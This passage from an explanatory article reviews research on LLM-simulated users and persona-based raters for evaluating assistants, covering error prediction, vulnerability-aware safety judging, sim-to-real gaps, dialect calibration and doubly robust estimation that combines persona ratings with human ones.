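Jiang and colleagues propose asking the model to predict what a particular learner will do next instead of role-playing the learner. They argue that role-play requires a model to suppress the right answer, whereas prediction uses it, because predicting where a student will go wrong requires knowing how to solve the problem.

One of their examples is a walk of 300 meters at 10 meters per minute and back at 15. The outward trip takes 30 minutes and the return 20, so the average speed is 600/50 = 12 meters per minute. HACHIMI-II predicts a student's answer in four steps:

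1. It summarizes the student's record. This student got 80% of 30 earlier questions right, but only 43% of the word problems. It also adds a matching persona from a collection of synthetic students to suggest traits such as confidence.
2. It predicts how the student will handle this question. Here, it expects them to work out the travel times but then average the two speeds.
3. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the answer, such as one step of reasoning and no more than three sentences.
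4. The model writes an answer within those limits, which in this case is 12.5.

The real student also got this question wrong, while the role-playing methods all answered 12. Across the tutoring transcripts, HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of real errors in one dataset and 56.5% in the other, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-playing methods. An error counted as reproduced only if it matched the real one in the type of knowledge involved, the step where it occurred and its cause.

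Without the second step, the simulated ENEM students' average accuracy rose from 38% to 80%, while real students averaged 39%. This is good evidence that predicting the error explicitly is what helps. It is weaker evidence against role-play as such, because no method in the study had the model play the student after receiving the same predicted error.

HACHIMI-II also makes errors that the real students didn't make. On the dataset where it reproduced 56.5% of real errors, its other scores imply that it erred in about 44% of the turns where the student made no error, and that only about a quarter of its errors matched real ones. Researchers who used it to decide which explanations confuse people would get many false alarms.

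To use this approach for ratings, a researcher could replace "You are a first-time tenant. Which answer do you prefer?" with "At which step would this tenant first go wrong?" The rater might predict that the tenant won't find the valve, and then check whether each answer helps her find it. The prediction is also easier to test than a preference, because researchers can watch tenants try to follow the instructions. But HACHIMI-II relies on a record of what each student got right and wrong. A persona described only as a "novice" has no such record, so the rater would have to use general knowledge of where beginners struggle.

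### The same advice for users at different risk

Sometimes a persona gives raters the facts they need, so they don't have to act the part. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends losing no more than one or two pounds a week, eating at least 1,200 calories a day and combining cardio with strength training. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A rater who knows the user's age and medical history can see why.

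This example comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice about health and personal finance. The study covered four themes in each area, such as managing debt and buying a home, with six questions per theme based on Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no information about the user.

To create the user profiles, the researchers recruited people through Prolific who had a postgraduate degree and reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. For each theme, these professionals invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and limited technical literacy. Highly vulnerable clients had several of these problems. The professionals first described each client and the risks of unsafe advice, then filled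 in a profile of 14 facts. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each theme, 72 in all.

The evaluator was also a language model, OpenAI's o3. It considered how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards, then gave a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the same answers once for a generic user and once for the user in each profile. These are the average scores:

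| What the judge received | Health: GPT-5 | Health: Claude | Health: Gemini | Finance: GPT-5 | Finance: Claude | Finance: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell by about two points, from "safe" (5) to "somewhat unsafe" (3). For users with low vulnerability, they rose slightly. A judge without a profile therefore seems to rate responses as if the user were fairly secure, and its average score doesn't reflect the greater risk to the people most likely to be harmed.

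The profiles didn't change which model did best. GPT-5 scored highest or tied for highest in every row, and Claude scored lowest. A developer could have ranked these three models without any profiles, but would have been wrong to conclude that the models' answers were safe for everyone.

The assistants hadn't been given the profiles either, so their answers couldn't take into account that a user had been treated for anorexia. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what matters most for safe advice or regular chatbot users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings mostly picked the same facts. For highly vulnerable users, the scores from the judge with the profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below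 the scores from a judge without it. A judge without the full profile therefore misses some risks even when users disclose a few facts about themselves.

### Facts to reason from, or a person to imitate

The persona of the 17-year-old differs from "answer as a novice" because it includes a fact that changes the likely outcome of the advice. The rater works out the consequences using their own knowledge of eating disorders. A doctor should be better at this than someone with no medical training, whereas expertise hinders a rater who has to imitate a novice. The rater is also judging what serves the 17-year-old, not what she would choose, so a low safety rating can be right even if she likes the advice about calories.

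Many personas can serve either purpose, depending on the question. A rater asked whether the tenant can complete each step can reason from the fact that she doesn't own a wrench, but a rater asked which answer she would enjoy can use that fact only as a clue to her character. Cao and Huang's list of known concepts is useful because it lets the rater replace part of the imitation with a check against facts. A demographic label rarely supports this kind of reasoning, unless the attribute itself affects the outcome, as age does with some medicines.

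A factual persona can still lead to stereotyping, though. A judge that reads about a low income, debt and poor health may lower its score because the person sounds vulnerable, without finding anything harmful to them in the answer. Some drop was almost inevitable, because the professionals designed the profiles around the risks of bad advice and the judge's prompt told it to rate safety for that particular user. Kempermann and colleagues could test for stereotyping by giving the judge profiles whose problems are unrelated to the question, such as credit card debt when someone asks about a sore knee. They could also include answers that already deal with the user's risk. If the scores fell just as far in these cases, the judge would be reacting to the description rather than the advice.

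Nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with experts' ratings of the same answers. Kempermann and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, and they warn that the exact scores depend on the prompt, the scale and the choice of judge. They see some evidence of reliability in the pattern being the same for all three models and both subjects. But the same judge produced all the scores, so any bias it has toward vulnerable-sounding users would affect all of them.

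The invented clients aren't a representative sample of users. Nobody followed the advice either, so the two-point drop measures a judge's expectation of harm, not actual harm. The most useful next step would be to have doctors and financial advisers rate a sample of the answers, some with the profile and some without. If their scores also fell by about two points, and for the same answers, developers would have good reason to trust the judge's ratings of the rest.

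## Simulated users who hold a conversation and then rate it

A simulated user asks the questions as well as rating the answers, whereas most of the raters described so far judged answers to someone else's question. A developer gives a language model a persona and a goal, such as a first-time tenant who wants a leaking tap fixed, and has it exchange messages with the assistant until it judges the matter settled. The model then gives a satisfaction rating.

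The model therefore both writes the user's messages and rates the assistant, so an error in the messages affects the rating. Suppose the assistant begins with "isolate the supply". A real tenant might ask what that means, turn the wrong valve and come back annoyed. The simulated tenant replies that she has shut off the water and is ready for the next step, because the model can interpret the phrase (an example of competence leakage) and doesn't have to work a real tap. If the model then gives the assistant five out of five, the rating may be fair for the simulated conversation, but a real tenant would have had a different one.

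### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with 451 people in the United States. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer service for an airline or a shop and can look up and change records. Each of the 165 tasks describes a customer's goal and constraints. Three people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

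The people were playing a part too, and a real traveler might have been less patient than a participant told to book a flight to Seattle. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played the customer badly or answered the survey carelessly, which may have removed some realistically sloppy customers. But people and models had the same instructions, so the comparison between them is still useful.

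The models wrote very different messages. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error, tried again with a user ID and later admitted that he wasn't sure which order it was, taking eight turns in all. GPT-4o gave the same name and zip code in a full sentence, the assistant found the order immediately, and GPT-4o thanked it after three turns. These two customers should answer a survey question about effort differently, even if both answer honestly.

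With people, the assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks. With most general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%.

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover the user's messages: communication style, how much information they contain, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For each measure, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

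similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's value and H is the human one. For GPT-4o's politeness this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The other two parts measure how closely the assistant's success rates and the survey ratings match those obtained with people.

Groups of participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

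### Higher ratings for the same conversations

To study the verdict, Zhou and colleagues had language models complete the survey about the same conversations that participants had rated. The models' messages can't explain any difference here, because people had written them. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the models tested, differed from them as follows:

| Survey question | Number of options | GPT-5.1's average minus people's |
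|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 |
| Did it complete your task? | 5 | −0.15 |

The error on human-likeness is more than half the distance from "no" to "yes". The model often rated the assistant as natural when the person who had talked to it found it robotic. But it rated task success slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them. A simulator that rates its own conversations will probably be further off, because those conversations are easier and it also rates them generously.

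The index converts the average difference between survey ratings into a score out of 100. The models scored between 62 and 78 on this part, and people scored 97.4. The human score is hard to believe if it describes individual conversations, because two people would have to give identical ratings on a five-point scale about nine times out of ten. It may instead come from averages over many conversations, which would exaggerate the models' disadvantage.

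Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction wouldn't show whether the assistant had done its job, because a customer can be happy with a polite assistant that booked the wrong flight. τ-bench automatically checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. The check may be wrong in some of these cases, since later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. But *GAUGE* (2026) reports a similar problem on a successor to τ-bench, where 23 of the 40 conversations that a human panel rated satisfactory had failed. LLM judges did about as badly, since 48% to 60% of the conversations they rated satisfactory had failed.

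### Do simulated users rank assistants as people do?

Someone choosing between assistants may only need to know which one people would rate higher. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users on this, using 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. The crowdworkers got help with a math problem or writing a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. They chose their own problems and topics, so their ratings are closer to first-person ratings than those on τ-bench.

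GPT-4o then played each crowdworker in a new conversation with the same assistant. In the basic version, it was given only the task and relevant background. Other versions added a profile that a model had extracted from the crowdworker's real conversation, including which concepts the person struggled with, how long their messages were and how they reacted to suggestions. A separate LLM judge, rather than the simulated user, rated the new conversations.

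Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each assistant at each difficulty level or document type, which gave 27 groups per task. They compared the order of the groups using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Conversations that the LLM judge rated | Math | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| People's own | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
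| Simulated, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The judge ranked the groups well when it read people's own conversations and much worse when it read GPT-4o's basic imitations. Much of the error therefore came from the imitated messages. Some drop was inevitable, because a new conversation can go differently. In 78.5% of pairs of crowdworkers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, the two people gave it different ratings.

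The profiles may have helped partly by revealing how the original conversation went. If someone struggled with a bad tutor, their profile may describe a frustrated person. GPT-4o would then act frustrated with the same tutor, and the judge would give the tutor a lower score. To rule this out, researchers could take profiles from conversations with one assistant and use them to simulate conversations with another.

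The profiles also helped less with the simpler question of which assistant is best overall. In math, the basic simulator ranked the nine assistants almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best profile. On documents, the correlation was only 0.22 for the basic simulator and 0.37 for the best profile. But people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.4 and 8.9 on documents, so there may have been little real difference to detect.

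### The right order with the wrong scores

Dou and colleagues adjusted the human ratings for how generous each crowdworker was, and a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores anyway. A simulator can therefore do well on their test even if all its ratings are too high. Here are invented average ratings, out of 5, for three assistants:

| Assistant | People | Generous simulator | Endlessly patient simulator |
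|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| C, which asks ten questions before helping | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The generous simulator's score is always 3 + 0.4 × the human score, so it ranks the assistants in the correct order. But a company that requires a rating of at least 4 would release all three, although only A meets that requirement with human ratings. The company would also underestimate the benefit of switching from C to A, which raises the human score by a full point but the simulated score by only 0.4.

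The patient simulator ranks the assistants in the wrong order because its error varies by assistant. It doesn't penalize questions, so it rewards C for asking them, even though this habit annoys people. Inflated scores leave a ranking unchanged only if the inflation doesn't favor one kind of assistant over another.

Dou and colleagues' results contain a real example that resembles the generous simulator. They later had simulated users with a fixed set of profiles test 18 assistants, including six that people had also rated. These are the average ratings for math tutoring, out of 10:

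| Assistant | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 5.67 | 6.35 |

The simulators rank the assistants in the same order as people do, but five of the six simulated scores are too high, by up to a full point. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini shrinks from 0.64 in the human ratings to 0.10 in the simulated ones. People and simulators worked on different sets of problems, so comparisons of individual scores are only approximate. The matching order is still encouraging evidence for the ranking, particularly because the simulators used the same profiles with every assistant, so the profiles couldn't reveal how people had got on with each one.

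A correct ranking is enough to choose between two versions of an assistant, or to narrow 50 candidate prompts to the five that people will test. It isn't enough to claim that 80% of customers would be satisfied, to decide whether an assistant is good enough to release, or to judge whether an improvement is worth its cost.

Training an assistant also depends mainly on the order of the simulated ratings if the method rewards whichever of several attempts scored best. But the simulator then has to rank individual conversations, which is much harder than ranking assistants by their average ratings. In Dou and colleagues' study, the correlation for single conversations never exceeded 0.39 on either task.

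### One simulated score for different speakers

The correct level may also differ between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person attempted four of 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

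The study measured whether the assistant completed the tasks, not how satisfied people were. The researchers picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, on which the assistant had succeeded with a simulated user in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, for example, the assistant succeeded with 39% of US participants, an error of 21 points.

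| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate averages 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Race and dialect always coincided in the study, so it can't show which of them matters. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

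Even a perfect simulator would show some calibration error, because a task that failed in all five runs may have failed by chance and would sometimes succeed in another run. This probably explains part of why people succeeded on 31% of the supposedly impossible tasks. It doesn't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups faced the same pool of tasks.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The assistant alone was at fault in 49% of the conversations with simulated users and 24% of those with people. Human users were more often at fault, for example because they misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on complaints from simulated users would work on the assistant's own mistakes and overlook its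 failure to handle mistakes made by customers.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced its calibration error for some groups but increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. As with demographic conditioning of LLM judges, describing the group didn't reliably bring the model closer to its members.

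Zhou and colleagues had no more success when they used their own findings to write a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7% before the change. People did so in 6%. The model's index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Training simulators on real users' messages

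Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Its messages were more varied than GPT-4o's, and it was much better at recognizing when a real user would end the conversation.

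GPT-4o scored 74.6% as an assistant on a set of coding and math tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks in the same setting, so it could be too low. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which they attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complex instructions, so a simulator can make an assistant's work harder in ways that people don't.

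*ChatBench* (2025) gives better evidence for training simulators because it compares simulated results with real ones. Before training, its simulator couldn't reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how often a person and an AI system would answer a question correctly together. Training on real conversations about 237 questions raised the correlation between its results and people's on 159 other questions by 22 to 26 points. But those results are accuracy scores, and neither this simulator nor UserLM-8b rates the assistant.

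Real conversations rarely contain ratings to learn from. For *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify users' reactions in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. It labeled 14% of the reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. It also wrote what each user might have been thinking and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained simulators of several sizes to produce similar private thoughts and a rating before each message.

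On conversations held back from training, the largest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for a prompted model of the same size. Gemini also wrote the reference ratings, so this mostly measures how well the simulator learned to imitate Gemini's guesses about users. The researchers also report that their simulators' ratings correlate better with real users' ratings than prompted models' ratings do at the same size. A better correlation could improve the ranking of assistants, but the ratings may still be too high.

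## Combining persona ratings with ratings from real people

If a simulator's scores are always a point too high, a developer can subtract a point, but must first compare some of the scores with real ratings to find the error. But the people a company can recruit as raters usually differ from the people who will use its assistant. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) compares the raters of DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety ratings, with US census figures. About 65% of the raters had a college degree, compared with 38% of the population, and 46% were aged 18 to 28, compared with 25% of the population.

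Studies also lose raters. DICES excluded 19 of its 123 raters for failing attention checks, and 104 of the 1,500 people who joined PRISM filled in the background survey but gave no ratings. If the lost raters would have rated differently from those who stayed, the remaining ratings are skewed. Sampling bias covers both these missing ratings and the wrong mix of raters or conversations.

An LLM judge can produce persona ratings for any mix of users, with no dropouts, but those ratings may be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues combine persona ratings with ratings from real people so that each can make up for the other's faults.

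### Three simpler estimates

Suppose a company wants to know how users will rate its home-repair assistant, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the users will be first-time tenants, who would give it 3 on average, and half will be experienced homeowners, who would give it 4. The average across all users would therefore be 3.5, but the company doesn't know this. It has ratings from 20 tenants and 80 homeowners.

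The cheapest option is to have an LLM judge play tenants and homeowners in equal numbers and average its ratings. If the judge rates too high, the average might be 4.4. The mix of users is already right, so having the judge play more of them won't correct the ratings. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) distinguishes between errors in the mix and errors in the answers for simulated consumer panels, and cautions against assuming that reweighting a panel is enough. It cites a comparison with a US election survey in which 48% of the estimated links between people's traits and their answers differed significantly between simulated and real respondents. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign.

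If the company instead averaged the ratings it has from people, it would get 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, which is too high because homeowners are overrepresented. Recruiting another 1,000 raters in the same way would make the company more confident in this average without correcting the error.

It could also reweight the human ratings to resemble the intended users. The weight for each rater is

weight = (share among intended users / share among raters) / probability of completing the rating

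If everyone finishes, each tenant counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each homeowner 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted average is 3.5, which is correct.

Reweighting works here because there is one trait with two values. A real evaluation has to match users on age, gender, race and education, and also match their conversations. Most combinations are rare, so researchers have to estimate the weights with a model, and a small error in a small share produces a large error in the weight. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* explains why existing methods for estimating these weights can fail on text, which takes very many numbers to describe. Guerdan and colleagues first compress each exchange between user and assistant to 15 numbers.

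### Predicting the ratings, then correcting the predictions

Guerdan and colleagues' estimate starts with a model that predicts how a person with given traits would rate a given conversation. The model learns from the real raters, and the persona rating is one of its inputs. Researchers use it to predict ratings for the intended users, then check its predictions against the real raters' ratings and add the weighted average error:

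estimate = (1/N_t) Σ m(w_i, p_i) + (1/N_s) Σ a_j × [ y_j − m(w_j, p_j) ]

The first sum runs over N_t cases from the intended use, and the second runs over N_s cases from the available raters. For each case, w is the person's traits and the conversation, p is the persona rating, and m is the predicted rating. For the real raters, y is the rating they gave and a is their weight, which is zero if they dropped out.

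Suppose the company's model predicts 4.0 for everyone. This is right for homeowners but a point too high for tenants. The predicted mean for the intended users is 4.0. Among the real raters, the average error is 0 for homeowners and −1 for tenants, so the weighted average error is

(20 × 2.5 × (−1) + 80 × 0.625 × 0) / 100 = −0.5

The corrected estimate is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5.

Persona ratings can improve the model's predictions if they rise and fall with people's ratings, even if they are inaccurate. If they are always half a point too high, for example, the model can learn to subtract half a point. If they are unrelated to people's ratings, the model can learn to ignore them, and the company has wasted some computing time.

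A model can look accurate on ratings it was trained on, which would make the correction too small. Guerdan and colleagues therefore split the real ratings into five parts. They train the model on four parts, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until they have measured errors on every part.

### Why one good model can be enough

Statisticians call an estimate of this kind doubly robust because it can survive a failure of either the prediction model or the weights.

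If the predictions are right, the errors average out to zero for tenants and for homeowners, so the correction is zero however the company weights the two groups. If the weights are right, the correction removes whatever error the predictions have. For example, a model that predicted 5 for everyone would be two points too high for tenants and one point too high for homeowners. The weighted average error would be −1.5, and adding that to 5 would still give an estimate of 3.5.

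When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias is the average, over the raters, of

(correct weight − weight used) × (predicted rating − true average rating)

Suppose the company gives each tenant a weight of 2 instead of 2.5, and the model still predicts 4.0 for everyone. Tenants make up 20% of the raters, their weight is off by 0.5, and their predicted rating is off by 1, so the bias is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and the estimate is 3.6. Halving the prediction error halves the bias, and halving both errors cuts it to a quarter. If the company doesn't weight the raters, the correction is −0.2 and the estimate is 3.8, no better than the plain average.

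The formal guarantee for the confidence intervals requires both models to approach the truth as the data grow, and the product of their errors to become small compared with 1/√N. A good model can make up for one that converges slowly, but one good model is not enough if the other stays wrong however much data there is.

### Tests on synthetic data, PRISM and DICES

To test the method, Guerdan and colleagues needed cases in which they knew the right answer and could vary the sampling bias. They built three:

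- The synthetic data are entirely invented, with five yes-or-no traits and a known formula for the ratings.
- The PRISM test uses 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 played the raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. The available sample consists of conversations on controversial topics, and the target consists of ordinary ones.
- The DICES test uses 300 real conversations, each with 25 people's safety ratings from 1 to 4. The available sample contains conversations with one type of harm, and the target contains conversations with several.

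For the main tests, the researchers made artificial persona ratings by adding a fixed bias and random noise to the "human" ratings. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth on average and how often its 95% confidence interval contained the truth (it should be 95% of the time). RePPI is an existing method that also combines human ratings with a model's predictions, but it assumes the human raters are a random sample of the target.

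| Estimate | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: interval right | PRISM: error | PRISM: interval right | DICES: error | DICES: interval right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of persona ratings | 0.37 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Average of human ratings | 0.73 | 6% | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighted human ratings | 0.48 | 0% | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Predictions with no correction | 0.06 | 44% | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
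| RePPI | 0.10 | 56% | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 0.07 | 85% | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.03 | 100% | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The method in the last row works best. The method above it estimates the mix of users and the dropout rate separately and divides one by the other, which compounds their errors. The last method avoids this by learning the weight in one step, which raised the share of correct intervals on DICES from 32% to 86%.

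The researchers had added a bias of a tenth of the scale, so the persona average's error of 10 points on PRISM isn't evidence about real personas. The 25-point error from reweighting is more informative. Reweighting multiplies whole ratings by the weights, so if the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, a true mean of 80 becomes 56. The doubly robust estimate multiplies only the prediction errors, which are much smaller, so the same fault in the weights causes a smaller error.

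The plain average of human ratings was off by only 1.3 points out of 100 on PRISM and 0.1 points on the four-point DICES scale. Many product decisions wouldn't change over errors this small. The doubly robust method's main benefit in these tests is a realistic margin of error, since the intervals around the plain average never contained the true value on either dataset.

### Where the method starts to fail

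The doubly robust intervals remained valid across a range of dropout rates, but only while the difference between the available and target samples was moderate. Guerdan and colleagues measure this difference with the Sinkhorn distance, a variant of the Wasserstein distance. This distance has no everyday unit, so the result doesn't translate into a rule such as "no more than twice as many graduates as in the population". On DICES, averaged over all conditions, the intervals missed the true value about one time in seven instead of one in 20, so the method was failing in some of them.

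The intervals also depended on persona quality, and on PRISM and DICES they were valid when the artificial persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. Real LLM judges playing DICES raters had lower correlations, from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. Several still produced intervals about as reliable as those from artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6. The comparison doesn't include a doubly robust estimate without persona ratings, so it's hard to tell how much those ratings help.

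When the researchers varied both the conversations and the raters, the conversations accounted for most of the difference between the samples. The DICES results are therefore also better evidence about unfamiliar conversations than about unrepresentative raters.

### People with the same traits who rate differently

The method assumes that people with the same recorded traits would give the same conversation the same ratings on average, whether they are recruited raters or intended users. In symbols, if Y is the rating and W is the traits and conversation,

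P(Y | W) among available raters = P(Y | W) among intended users

Correcting for age, gender, race and education may not be enough, because Orlikowski and colleagues found these traits almost useless for predicting the ratings of new people. Suppose that having a leak right now makes people rate a fourteen-step guide one point lower, and that nobody records whether they have one. If 10% of the raters and 90% of the users have a leak, the corrected estimate will be 0.8 points too high, and its confidence interval won't reflect this error. Researchers can at least work out how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to change their conclusion. *Causal effect on a target population* calculates the bias from a missing trait for this purpose, in the case where researchers apply a measured treatment effect to a different population and face the same problem.

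Dropout requires a similar assumption, that raters who quit resemble raters with the same traits who finish rating the same conversation. But a rater who stops because a conversation upsets her would probably have rated it less safe than someone who carries on.

Guerdan and colleagues' tests couldn't measure how often the first assumption fails among real users. On DICES, the "available" and "intended" raters both came from the DICES pool, in different proportions. On PRISM, GPT-5 received only the four traits of the person it was playing, so two raters with the same traits could differ only by chance. A harder test would be to collect ratings from crowdworkers and from an assistant's actual users, hide the users' ratings, and check whether the method could recover their average.

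The correction also fails if a group is absent from the human sample. If all 100 of the company's raters are homeowners, the weight for tenants would be 0.5 divided by zero. The model still predicts 4.0 for everyone, its errors on homeowners average zero, and the corrected estimate is 4.0 instead of 3.5. This error can't be detected from the calculation because there are no tenant ratings to compare with the prediction. The estimate for tenants rests on what the model inferred from persona ratings and homeowners, and LLM judges playing members of a demographic group can move further from that group's ratings.

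A tiny sample is only slightly better. With two tenants among 100 raters, each has a weight of 25, so if one of them is in a bad mood and rates the assistant a point lower, the estimate falls by 0.25.

### Being measured and having a say

Even if all these assumptions hold and the company's estimate for tenants is exactly right, the company still hasn't asked the tenants anything. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing people with language models conflicts with some of the reasons for involving people, and that better models wouldn't resolve this conflict.

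Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for such replacements: 13 papers or reports and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight aimed to represent more kinds of people, and six aimed to protect participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept these concerns as real. They also list practical obstacles, such as models' poor representation of minority opinions, and concede that technical progress may remove them.

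Their deeper objection is that simulating participants shifts power to the developer. Real participants can refuse to take part, withhold data, complain, or report a company to a regulator or a newspaper, but simulated ones do none of this unless the developer arranges it. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that some proposals would simulate marginalized groups as a remedy for excluding them.

A real tenant asked to rate two answers might say that both are bad and that she wants to know when her landlord has to pay. The company can then learn that it asked the wrong question. A rater using a persona only fills in the form, and a doubly robust estimate of the average rating can't include an option that the form left out. An accurate estimate also doesn't show that tenants agreed to have a model rate answers on their behalf, or that they would accept a decision based on the estimate.

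Agnew and colleagues also point out that researchers interpret a participant's answer partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. If an alien pressed "2" on a seven-point preference scale, a researcher would have little reason to think the alien preferred the first design. Researchers have more basis for interpreting a language model's answer, because the model learned from human text, but less than they have for interpreting another person's.

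The objection is strongest when a company claims to have consulted a group or when the ratings decide how an assistant treats that group. It is weaker for routine comparisons of two answers about taps. Crowdworkers who click A or B for a fee have little influence over the assistant either, and Agnew and colleagues warn that taking part in a process doesn't guarantee any power over it. When the material is vicious or disturbing, sparing people the work is also a benefit.

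Guerdan and colleagues' correction still depends on ratings from real people, but their method could make it easier to neglect a group. A company with five tenants among its raters, for example, might accept a wide confidence interval instead of recruiting 50 more.

### Using persona ratings to decide whom to ask

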